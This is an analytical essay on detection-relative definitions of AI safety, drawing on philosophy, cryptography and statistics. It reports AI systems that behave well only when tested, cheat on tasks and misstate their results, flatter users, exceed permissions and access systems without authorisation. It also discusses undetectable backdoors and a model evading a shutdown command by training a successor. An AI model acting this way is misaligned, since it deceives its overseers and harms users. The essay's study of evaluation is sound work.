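A test can also leave a disposition intact but block its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fragile glass in packing material, which is still fragile even though it would survive a blow. Similarly, a test environment with no internet connection could hide a system's tendency to send private data to strangers.

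Lewis's repair holds the cause of the disposition fixed. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as a certain microstructure, and would break if someone struck it and it *kept* that property for long enough. For Ana's chatbot, we ask what the audit would find if the company left the settings alone, which exposes the company that switches them. The repair does not help with the packed glass, and *Minkish dispositions* argues that Lewis's analysis fails too. It also does not help with a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, because the same unaltered model produces both the good behaviour in tests and the harmful behaviour outside them.

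Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by specifying the conditions more precisely. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, rather than whenever it is struck. Similarly, a system would be safe if D would find no harm when neither the system nor anyone else reacted to being examined. This is probably the best version of the definition, but nobody may be able to carry out such an examination. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that scored behaviour is always observed behaviour, so scoring cannot separate a system that always complies from one that complies only when observed. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. A defender could exclude anything that might stop D from finding the harm,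 but then D would find any harm there was, and the definition would only require that there be none.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman gave a different account of dispositions, which allows for degrees. They hold that a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which something strikes it, and more fragile than another glass if it would break in a greater proportion. By analogy, one AI system would be safer than another if it would cause harm in a smaller proportion of the situations in which people use it. That is close to the engineers' definition of safety as low risk, and it doesn't mention a detector.

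### The operationalist defence

All four arguments assume that there is a fact about harm that detectors can get right or wrong. The American physicist Percy Bridgman would have questioned that. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and every existing pressure gauge broke down. He had to invent new measures, and he thought hard about what a quantity could mean when nobody could measure it. In 1927, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For Bridgman, length measured with a metre stick and length measured by timing a beam of light were, strictly speaking, two concepts. People could use one name for both if the results agreed wherever both methods worked.

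Someone who took this view of safety could answer all the arguments. They could say that detectors that disagree are measuring different things, so there is no conflict. They could say that the word "safe" has no meaning where there is no detector, so it is false that everything there is safe. They could also deny that there is any fact behind the measurement that could explain its result, and say that it is meaningless to ask what a system does when no possible procedure could check.

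The drawback is that no detector can ever be wrong. Donald Gillies objected that if a method of measurement defines a concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid. OpenAI could not have concluded that its launch tests for the GPT-4o update missed something, only that the update was safe by one set of operations and unsafe by another. Replacing a poor test with a better one would only change which concept was being measured. Carl Hempel had a related worry that science would break up into endless separate concepts of length, temperature and everything else. Bridgman himself later admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

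Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century English potter, measured kiln temperatures too high for any existing thermometer by how much clay shrank in the heat. Converted to Fahrenheit, his figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that this could not be right, because silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat. He relied on what any chemist knew from heating silver, not on readings from a rival thermometer. Similarly, some of the testers who tried the GPT-4o update had grounds for doubting its clean results, although OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

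Operational definitions can still be useful if people treat them as provisional. Antoine Lavoisier defined a chemical element as a substance that nobody had yet decomposed, which is in effect a detection-relative definition. It gave chemists a rule they could apply in the laboratory. His list of elements included lime, which Humphry Davy broke down in 1808. Chemists concluded that lime had always been a compound, not that it had been an element until that year.

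Psychologists who took up Bridgman's ideas after the Second World War mostly used operational definitions in this provisional way, according to the historian and philosopher Uljana Feest. Such a definition can also enter an argument about AI, as in a recent safety case from Google DeepMind. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the case treats the absence of stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) as equivalent to the absence of unacceptable harmful capabilities. The paper lists this equivalence as a candidate "felicitous falsehood", a statement that is useful although it isn't strictly true. The equivalence may be a reasonable working assumption, since a model that can't hide what it is doing is easier to control, but a model can also cause harm without stealth.

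### A standard that people can apply

A more practical defence is that a standard has to guide action, and nobody can act on facts that nobody can discover. If a developer may release only systems that in fact cause no harm, it will never know whether it has complied. Hansson asks how a designer can be responsible for future events "that she has no means to foresee". A developer can, however, have a test result when it decides whether to release a system.

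This is a good reason to write release rules in terms of tests, but not to define safety that way. A surgeon who wants to remove all of a tumour relies on a scan afterwards to judge whether she has. The scan can guide her next step without anyone defining "no tumour left" as "nothing on the scan". If the scan is clear and the cancer returns, she may be blameless, because she had no better scan. Hansson's question is about responsibility in this sense, and a designer can be blameless even if the product was dangerous.

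Developers also need guidance before the release decision, when they choose the tests. The aim of preventing harm provides some guidance, even though nobody can directly observe whether a developer has achieved it. It gives developers a reason to test for flattery as well as bomb-making, and to watch users for two months instead of two weeks. The constitutive reading can't guide the choice of tests, because it counts any system that passes the chosen tests as safe relative to them.

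### An actual detector or an ideal one

Anyone who uses the definition has to specify D. If D is an actual detector, with a budget and blind spots, then whether a system counts as safe depends partly on what the detector misses. Two identical chatbots can differ in safety because one had a careless auditor. A system that has counted as safe for a year can become unsafe when a better test replaces the old one, even though it treats its users the same way as before.

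If D is an ideal detector, it finds no harm from S by t if and only if S causes no harm by t. D can therefore be dropped from the definition without changing what counts as safe, which leaves an ordinary definition of safety as the absence of harm. This is stricter than the definition engineers use, since even a brake that fails once in a billion stops will eventually hurt someone. If the ideal detector looked for intolerable risk instead of harm, dropping it would leave the engineers' definition.

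An obvious compromise is to judge harm by the best detector that anyone could build by t at reasonable cost. A system would then count as safe if nobody could reasonably have known about its harms. That is a much better excuse than one company's carelessness, but it is still ignorance, and someone has to decide what "reasonable" means. Russ Shafer-Landau raised a similar problem for philosophers who hold that morality consists of whatever a suitable group of people would agree on. As Miller explains it, if the description of the group includes moral standards, then those standards do not come from the group's agreement. If it doesn't, the group might agree on something that conflicts with our deepest moral commitments. Similarly, if a reasonable detector is one that finds the harms that matter, then those harms matter before anyone builds a detector. If it is whatever tests the industry normally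 runs, then a system could pass them all and count as safe even though nobody who knew the facts would let a child use it.

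## How cryptography makes a detection-relative definition work

Cryptographers have built a mature science on defining security by what an attacker can find out. Under an older definition, an encryption method was secure if nobody could work out the message from its encrypted form. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, considered this too weak. They compared it to covering your face with a handkerchief, which doesn't stop your mother from recognising you or a stranger from seeing how tall you are. In a card game played over the telephone, for example, encryption could hide each card but still reveal its suit.

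Goldwasser and Micali set a much stricter standard, which applies to every yes-or-no question that is easy to answer from the message itself, such as whether it contains an odd number of ones. Encryption is secure if seeing the encrypted message doesn't let an attacker answer any such question noticeably better than they could without it. If the answer is yes for 60 per cent of messages, for example, an attacker can already be right 60 per cent of the time by always guessing yes, and the encrypted message must not let them do noticeably better. Nobody has to think of the questions in advance. Goldwasser and Micali proved that their own method meets this standard, provided that an old problem in number theory is hard.

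### Computational indistinguishability

The general form of this idea is *computational indistinguishability*. Let Y be a fair coin that someone tosses a million times, and let X be a program that stretches 128 coin tosses, the "seed", into a string of a million heads and tails. A test D is any procedure that takes such a string and outputs 1 or 0. The quantity

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

measures how well D tells the two sources apart. It is 0 if D outputs 1 equally often for both, and 1 if D always gets the source right. X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if this gap is negligible for every efficient test D.

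"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a size n, such as the length of the seed. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A gap is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, as 1/2^n does. Goldreich (2000), in *Pseudorandomness*, points out that an event with negligible probability remains negligible even if someone repeats the experiment as often as an efficient procedure could. But repetition can expose a small gap that stays fixed as n grows. For example, a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is hard to tell from a fair one in a single toss, but over 10,000 tosses it gives about 100 extra heads, and counting them will usually reveal the bias.

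If X passes every efficient test, it is a *pseudorandom generator*. Its output is still very different from real coin tosses, because a seed of 128 tosses has only 2^128 possible values, so X can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. A computer with unlimited time could identify X's output by trying every seed. *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich, 1990) proves that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are two efficient programs whose outputs are statistically very different but that no efficient test can tell apart.

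Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to the observer. In his example, Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses the result while it is in the air. The coin's motion already determines how it will land, but Bob can't work that out, so he is right half the time. With instruments and a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion, he might do much better. Still, a string that passes every efficient test is usually called *pseudo*random, which distinguishes it from a random one. By analogy, a system in which no efficient test could find harm would be "pseudosafe".

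### Harm as a test

Launch tests for a chatbot resemble the few statistical tests that programmers once used to check random-number generators. Goldreich warns that a generator that passes those tests may fail a new one, or fail in a use that nobody tried. The cryptographic definition also covers tests that nobody has built yet. Since no one can run them all, cryptographers need a proof. They usually show that any test that could tell X from Y would also solve a problem that experts believe is intractable, such as factoring very large numbers.

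This approach still relies on an unproven assumption. Pseudorandom generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that there are. The main evidence is that many people have tried and failed to break the likely candidates. But they have all worked on the same few public problems, whereas each new AI system has possibilities of its own that nobody has tested. The definition does at least fix the class of tests, so a company could not pass by weakening its detector.

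The definition also supports the best argument for a detection-relative standard of safety:

1. Suppose that the answers of an AI system, X, are computationally indistinguishable from those of an ideal system, Y, that is known to be safe.
2. Suppose that some efficient procedure, H, outputs 1 when an answer is harmful and 0 when it isn't.
3. Then H is itself one of the efficient tests.
4. So Pr[H(X) = 1] is at most Pr[H(Y) = 1] plus a negligible amount.

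In other words, harm that H could detect is practically no more likely with X than with the ideal system. Nobody has to run H or even know about it, so H could be a check that someone invents ten years from now.

Goldreich proves a more general result of this kind. If someone replaces an efficient program's coin tosses with the output of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient search has more than a negligible chance of finding an input where an efficient judge would notice the difference. For example, if a weather simulation gave clearly worse forecasts with the generator, running it and scoring the forecasts would be an efficient way to tell the generator from real coins, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient way exists.

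### Attackers and auditors

In encryption, the detector is the attacker. An encrypted message harms its owner only if an attacker extracts information from it, so if no attacker can, the message is harmless. That is why the constitutive reading suits secret messages so well. In AI safety, the detector is an auditor who is trying to protect users, so the auditor's failure to detect a harm may leave them exposed to it. Ana is in the worse job whether or not an auditor finds out why.

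The argument that treats harm as a test doesn't depend on who does the detecting, so it could still apply to AI. But it works only if there is a safe system to compare the AI with, the gap between them stays small over many answers, and some efficient procedure could check for the kind of harm in question.

It is difficult to choose a safe model to compare against, because cryptographers know exactly what a fair coin is but nobody has an ideal chatbot. A model that refused every request would be fairly harmless, but anyone could tell a useful model from it. The previous version of the model is a more natural choice, but if one in 100 of its answers does harm, a new version that is indistinguishable from it can do just as much harm. Consensus sampling relies on agreement among several models, so it at least doesn't require knowing which of them is safe.

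Even with a perfect reference, the requirement would be too strict. A chatbot that gave a good doctor's advice in longer sentences would fail, because counting words is an efficient test that distinguishes the two. A regulator could consider only tests for harm, but choosing those tests would again require an idea of harm that doesn't come from the tests themselves.

### A million answers

Suppose that researchers overcame these problems and proved that, for every efficient test, an AI system's answers differ from those of a perfectly safe system by at most one in a million. Each answer would then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm that an efficient procedure could check. Over many answers the chances can add up, so after a million answers the proof guarantees only that the probability of harm is at most 1, which is true of everything. If harmful answers came up independently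 at exactly that rate, the chance of at least one in a million answers would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

and a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would get there within a day.

Cryptographers also have to multiply the gap by the number of messages, but their gap is far smaller. If it is 1/2^128, the total after a trillion messages is still less than one in 10^26. They can reduce it further by using a longer key, while AI developers have no comparable setting to adjust.

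In principle, the argument can cover harm that takes years to spread through a society, if it allows a large enough class of tests. If the class included everything that could happen on Earth in the next 20 years, then people reading the system's answers, acting on them and filling in a survey in 2046 would count as one test. The argument would cover any harm that the survey could reveal. But nobody knows how to prove that an AI system would pass tests of that size. An auditor with a transcript has much less information, and may not know, for example, that an employer paid for Ana's advice. Nobody can run the next 20 years both with and without the system to compare the results, either.

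### Comparing predictions with reality

For programs that make predictions, the natural reference is what actually happens. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. In one version the outcomes are real, and in the other they are random draws from the program's probabilities. The program is *outcome indistinguishable*, for a given class of tests and a tolerance ε, if each test's probability of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between the two versions.

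The board's access can vary. It might see only the files and outcomes, or also the program's prediction for each patient. It might be able to run the program on patients it makes up, or to read the code. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that some patterns of outcomes are much harder to imitate once the board can run its own tests. They offer this as a scientific reason to give auditors at least that much access, especially where courts use such programs.

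But a program can pass and still give every patient the wrong probability. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, and no efficient procedure can distinguish the two groups from their files. A program that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of survival will pass. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can therefore produce "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

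Weaker guarantees can miss errors that are easier to find. One such guarantee is *calibration*, which Gopalan and Hu (2025) discuss in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 60 per cent of the days for which they predict a 60 per cent chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Similarly, a medical program can be calibrated across the whole population and still be badly wrong for a small group with an unusual medical history. Stronger versions of calibration cover such groups, but only the ones someone has chosen to include.

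In practice, the class of tests tends to be small. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) proves its guarantee for a finite list of tests, and the procedure in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses a single test, learned from data set aside for the purpose. Tight tolerances can also require very large programs. In the simpler of Dwork and colleagues' constructions, the size of the program grows in proportion to 1/ε², so a tolerance of one in a million could multiply it by a trillion. These methods can improve a predictor considerably, but the argument from harm as a test covers only the harms that the chosen tests would check.

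### Limits on filters and tests

Since 2025, researchers have used the same mathematics to show what auditors can't do. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that sit outside a language model and block dangerous prompts or answers. Their main result on prompts covers filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there could be a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing to solve.

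This shows that such a model is possible, but not that any company has one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may be contrived, though they point out that flaws that once looked contrived to cryptographers have led to real thefts. This theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but someone would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

Their result on answers bears more directly on undetectable harm. They note that filtering answers is trivial if harmful ones are easy to recognize, so they consider harm that depends on what happens in the world, by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, they prove that for every model there is a second, about equally fast, whose answers are harmful by some such measure. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if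 it uses more computing power than the models. This is consistent with the argument from harm as a test, because no efficient procedure can check this kind of harm.

The measure of harm in the proof is artificial, and real harms may be easier to check. Ball and colleagues give the more realistic example of an AI system that writes a complicated business plan to cut costs and subtly recommends dropping clients with certain characteristics. A filter might well miss that, but probably because it lacked information about the clients rather than computing time.

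Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asked what a model's good behaviour in tests shows about its behaviour elsewhere. The paper's theorem assumes that testers see only behaviour and make a finite number of observations, that models can respond to cues that a test is under way, and that some possible models behave well only when those cues are present. Under these assumptions, good test results cannot show whether a model always behaves well or does so only in tests.

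That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its practical relevance depends largely on whether real models satisfy them. Using only ordinary training, Santos-Grueiro taught a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the context had the same meaning but lacked the signal. The theorem also applies to models that are not deceptive but have adapted too closely to the format of their tests. According to Santos-Grueiro, tests can still expose failures and limit how badly a model behaves in the situations they cover.

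The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worries about situations that tests don't cover. In his published talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, he remarks that any model a reputable company releases will presumably have said in testing that it wants only to be helpful and honest. His concern is whether it will keep acting that way after release, and there are few theorems about how models behave on prompts unlike those in their training.

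Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, estimated how large the resulting errors can be. One of the examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Let ε be the share of test drives with snow, δ the share of the owner's drives with snow, and L the difference that snow makes to the car's average harm score, which runs from 0 to 1. Testers draw m drives at random and estimate the harm in real use. For either a safe car or an unsafe one that behaves identically without snow, their expected error is at least

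(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If it snows on one test drive in 10,000 but on every drive the owner takes, and L is 1, then the expected error after 1,000 test drives is at least 0.23. Even if it snowed on one test drive in 1,000, the testers would need 2,996 drives for a 95 per cent chance of seeing snow at least once.

Testers who choose each test based on earlier results could look for snow. Srivastava therefore considers dangerous conditions that follow no pattern testers could exploit, and proves that the expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε) in the worst case. With the same numbers that is only about 0.00002, so this result alone is not very alarming. A third, more worrying result uses functions that are hard to reverse without a secret key. It assumes that the people or systems using the model have the key, while the testers don't and can't compute the function themselves. The model could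 then behave badly on every input in real use, and no efficient tester could tell it from a safe one.

Srivastava also calculates how much it would help to probe the model's internals for the dangerous conditions. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the conditions are present and when they are absent, about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from testing are enough to estimate the harm to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. But the samples from real use seem to matter more than the probe. By the same inequality that Srivastava uses, anyone who could score the harm in each sample could reach the same precision and confidence by averaging about 740 of them. Developers may have no such samples before release, when a probe would be most valuable.

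### Undetectable does not mean unremovable

People can sometimes remove something they cannot detect. Aaronson makes this point about *backdoors*, hidden commands that change a model's behaviour. A 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and others argued that, for some kinds of model, people can plant backdoors that are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Aaronson says that other researchers have since found technical problems with the paper and that the question needs more work.

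Developers could use a backdoor for a good purpose, such as a shutdown command that even the model couldn't find in its own weights. But the model might escape the command without finding it, for instance by training a second AI system with the same goals and no such command. Similarly, retraining a model might remove a harmful backdoor that nobody had found, although if the backdoor was undetectable, no efficient test could confirm that it was gone.

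## What it shows when tests find no harm

Nobody can prove that a chatbot would pass every efficient test, so developers rely on the tests they can run. On the evidential reading, a clean result is evidence, but not proof, that the system is safe. The best defence of this reading is that people can't learn whether something is safe without some way of detecting harm. They used trials, medical records and autopsies, all of which are detectors, to learn that aspirin is fairly safe and asbestos isn't. Even someone who distrusts a company's tests needs another detector, such as users' complaints, to find what those tests missed.

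Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. Its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Someone who looks around a kitchen and sees no dog has excellent evidence that there is no dog, but poor evidence that there are no ants. Sometimes we can calculate how strong the evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each use of a system has the same small probability p of causing harm. Testers try n uses, chosen at random, with a detector that never misses. The chance that they find nothing is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound on p, statisticians look for the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

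(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Under this *rule of three*, if n tests find no harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests that find no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be zero, but the results are also consistent with 300,000 harmful events in a billion uses. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would reach a billion in under three years. An engineer would need three billion stops without a failure to show by testing alone that a brake fails less than once in a billion stops.

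A detector with sensitivity s reports harm in a random use with probability s × p, so the bound becomes 3/(s × n). With a sensitivity of 0.2, the bound after 10,000 clean tests is 0.15 per cent, or 1.5 million events in a billion uses. For the audit that samples 1,000 conversations with a sensitivity of 0.8, the same formula gives a detection limit of 3/800, or about one in 270.

OpenAI has tried to predict how a model will behave after release by simulating its deployment. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that this exercise, published in June 2026, used about 1.3 million conversations and could detect behaviours as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. Most tests are far less sensitive, but a behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

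The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers often choose prompts especially likely to cause harm, and finding no harm on those can be more reassuring than the rule suggests. But nobody can convert that result into a rate of harm for ordinary users.

### Checking the detector

The bound is only as good as the estimate of sensitivity. One way to check that estimate is to run the detector on cases known to involve harm.

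In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident.

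Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Catching all four known incidents is encouraging, especially since the earlier search failed because it didn't look in the right place. But four cases are too few to measure sensitivity well. A detector with a 47 per cent chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5 per cent of the time. Judging by those four alone, the search could be missing about half of all such incidents. The unknown ones may also be harder to find, since the known ones all happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

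### From a clean test to a probability

A board deciding whether to release a system may want to know how likely the system is to be harmful at all. That depends partly on what the board had reason to believe before the test. Suppose one in five systems of this kind is harmful, and a test flags half of the harmful ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are harmful, and the test flags 100 of them. The other 100 pass along with the 800 harmless ones, so 100 of the 900 systems that pass, or about 11 per cent, are harmful.

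In general, if π is the probability of harm before the test and s is the chance that the test flags a harmful system, Bayes' theorem gives

P(harmful | clean test) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

The clean test has nearly halved the probability of harm, to 11 per cent. A second clean test with the same sensitivity but unrelated blind spots would reduce it to about 6 per cent. If the second test had the same blind spots as the first, the probability would stay at 11 per cent, even after a hundred more such tests.

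How likely harm seems after a test finds none also depends on how likely it seemed before. The same result would lower one person's estimate from 50 to 33 per cent and another's from 2 to 1 per cent, so people who agree about the test can still disagree about whether to release the system.

### The GPT-4o update

When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, several tests had found no problem, and the most persuasive results came from users. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. These are reasonable ways to find out whether people like a model, but they can miss sycophancy because people often like flattery.

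The training had made this problem worse, because OpenAI used users' approval as part of both the training and the testing. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A good test result can be evidence of harm. If users are more likely to approve of a sycophantic update than of a sound one, their approval raises the probability that an update is sycophantic. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in five is sycophantic, and that users like 90 per cent of the sycophantic updates and 60 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 updates, users will like 180 sycophantic ones and 480 others, so 27 per cent of the updates they like will be sycophantic, compared with 20 per cent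 of all updates.

The expert testers had a better chance of noticing. In sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", these experienced model designers use a new model at length to see whether its behaviour feels right. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were also studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

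Suppose testers feel uneasy about six in ten sycophantic updates and two in ten others, whether or not users like them. Among the 660 updates that users liked, the testers would have doubts about 108 sycophantic ones and 96 others, so an update they doubted would have a 53 per cent chance of being sycophantic. On these assumptions, a vague feeling among a few testers is much stronger evidence than the approval of a large sample of users.

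OpenAI later concluded that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measures, but this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of earlier updates that felt slightly off to someone and turned out to be fine. If testers have doubts about almost every update, the company can learn very little from their doubts.

Real use revealed the harm that testing had missed, but only after users had been exposed to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, far more than the small group in the A/B test. Late on the Sunday after the rollout, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the full return to the old version took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would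 try some models before launch.

### No difference found

Developers often compare a new model with the one it replaces. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 test prompts and the new one to 26. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.7 to +1.9. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes an increase from 2 per cent to 3.9 per cent. For a chatbot that has a million conversations a day, that increase would mean 19,000 more harmful conversations each day.

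So "we found no difference" is a much weaker claim than "we showed that the two are equivalent". To support the stronger claim, the developer needs an *equivalence test*. The developer decides in advance how large a difference would matter, say half a percentage point, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The two models in the example fail this test. Makers of generic drugs have to pass a test of this kind to show that the body absorbs their product much as it absorbs the original.

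The two methods also give developers opposite incentives. Using fewer prompts widens the interval, which makes it easier to find no difference and harder to show equivalence. A developer who must show equivalence therefore has a reason to test more, and here would need thousands more prompts.

The margin should reflect how much extra harm people would accept, but the threshold reading in effect sets it at the smallest amount the test can detect.

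Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the scores are equivalent. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a technical report published with two new models in November, describes both as performing similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground, because he expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

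### Models that recognise tests

One reason scores might mislead is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. According to Mowshowitz's highlights of the GPT-6.2 card, GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two new models, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. The trade news site Forkast reported that the evaluation group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised when it was being tested.

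Models may recognise tests more often than these figures show, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did, even though Astra relied less on written reasoning.

When a model recognises a test, the test becomes less sensitive only if the model behaves differently as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some direct evidence on this. It describes an experiment in which models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The cheating rate of its successor, Claude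 Fable 5.2, fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent.

If Fable 5.2 cheats 34 per cent of the time when nobody mentions a test, then a test it recognised would reveal only about a fifth of its cheating. That is a sensitivity of 0.2, which multiplies the rule-of-three bound by five. But peralice calls this work, which took a few days, very tentative. It tried only one change to the prompt, chosen because it had looked the most telling in an earlier post. The model may also have recognised the test some of the time without the line, in which case the true loss of sensitivity would be larger.

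The same post describes how hard it can be to interpret a clean-looking result. Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the tasks in a larger benchmark, and peralice at first thought the automatic grader had flagged the few cases by mistake. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code. Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts on a separate programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

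More generally, suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and misbehaves k times as often in those as it otherwise would. If the detector has sensitivity s when the model doesn't recognise the test, its overall sensitivity is

s × (1 − r + r × k)

With r at one half and k at 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.6 × s. If the model recognises every test and never misbehaves in one, the sensitivity is zero and the rule of three gives no bound, however many tests the developer runs. If k is 1, recognition makes no difference. A model might even behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's models broke into real systems when their instructions described a simulation, and might not have done so if they had known the systems were real.

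OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0 per cent. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the cases. If those cases reveal nothing about its behaviour elsewhere, only the other half count, and the upper bound on how often it exceeds its authorisation doubles. If it also recognised the rest as tests without saying so, the result might show only how it behaves in tests.

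The result still has some value because the older model failed the same test so often. It shows that GPT-6 Astra can stay within its limits on such tasks, at least under those conditions. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that fairly states the evidential reading: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

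### Would the methods detect a higher risk?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. *Misalignment* here means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models, models it deliberately trained to misbehave, details of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

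METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

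That last doubt is about sensitivity. If a method finds no harm in eight out of ten dangerous models and in every safe one, then finding no harm lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent. A reader could accept every result in the report and still be almost as worried as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the company may have had better evidence that it didn't include. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

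The sensitivity of such methods would be hard to quantify reliably. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

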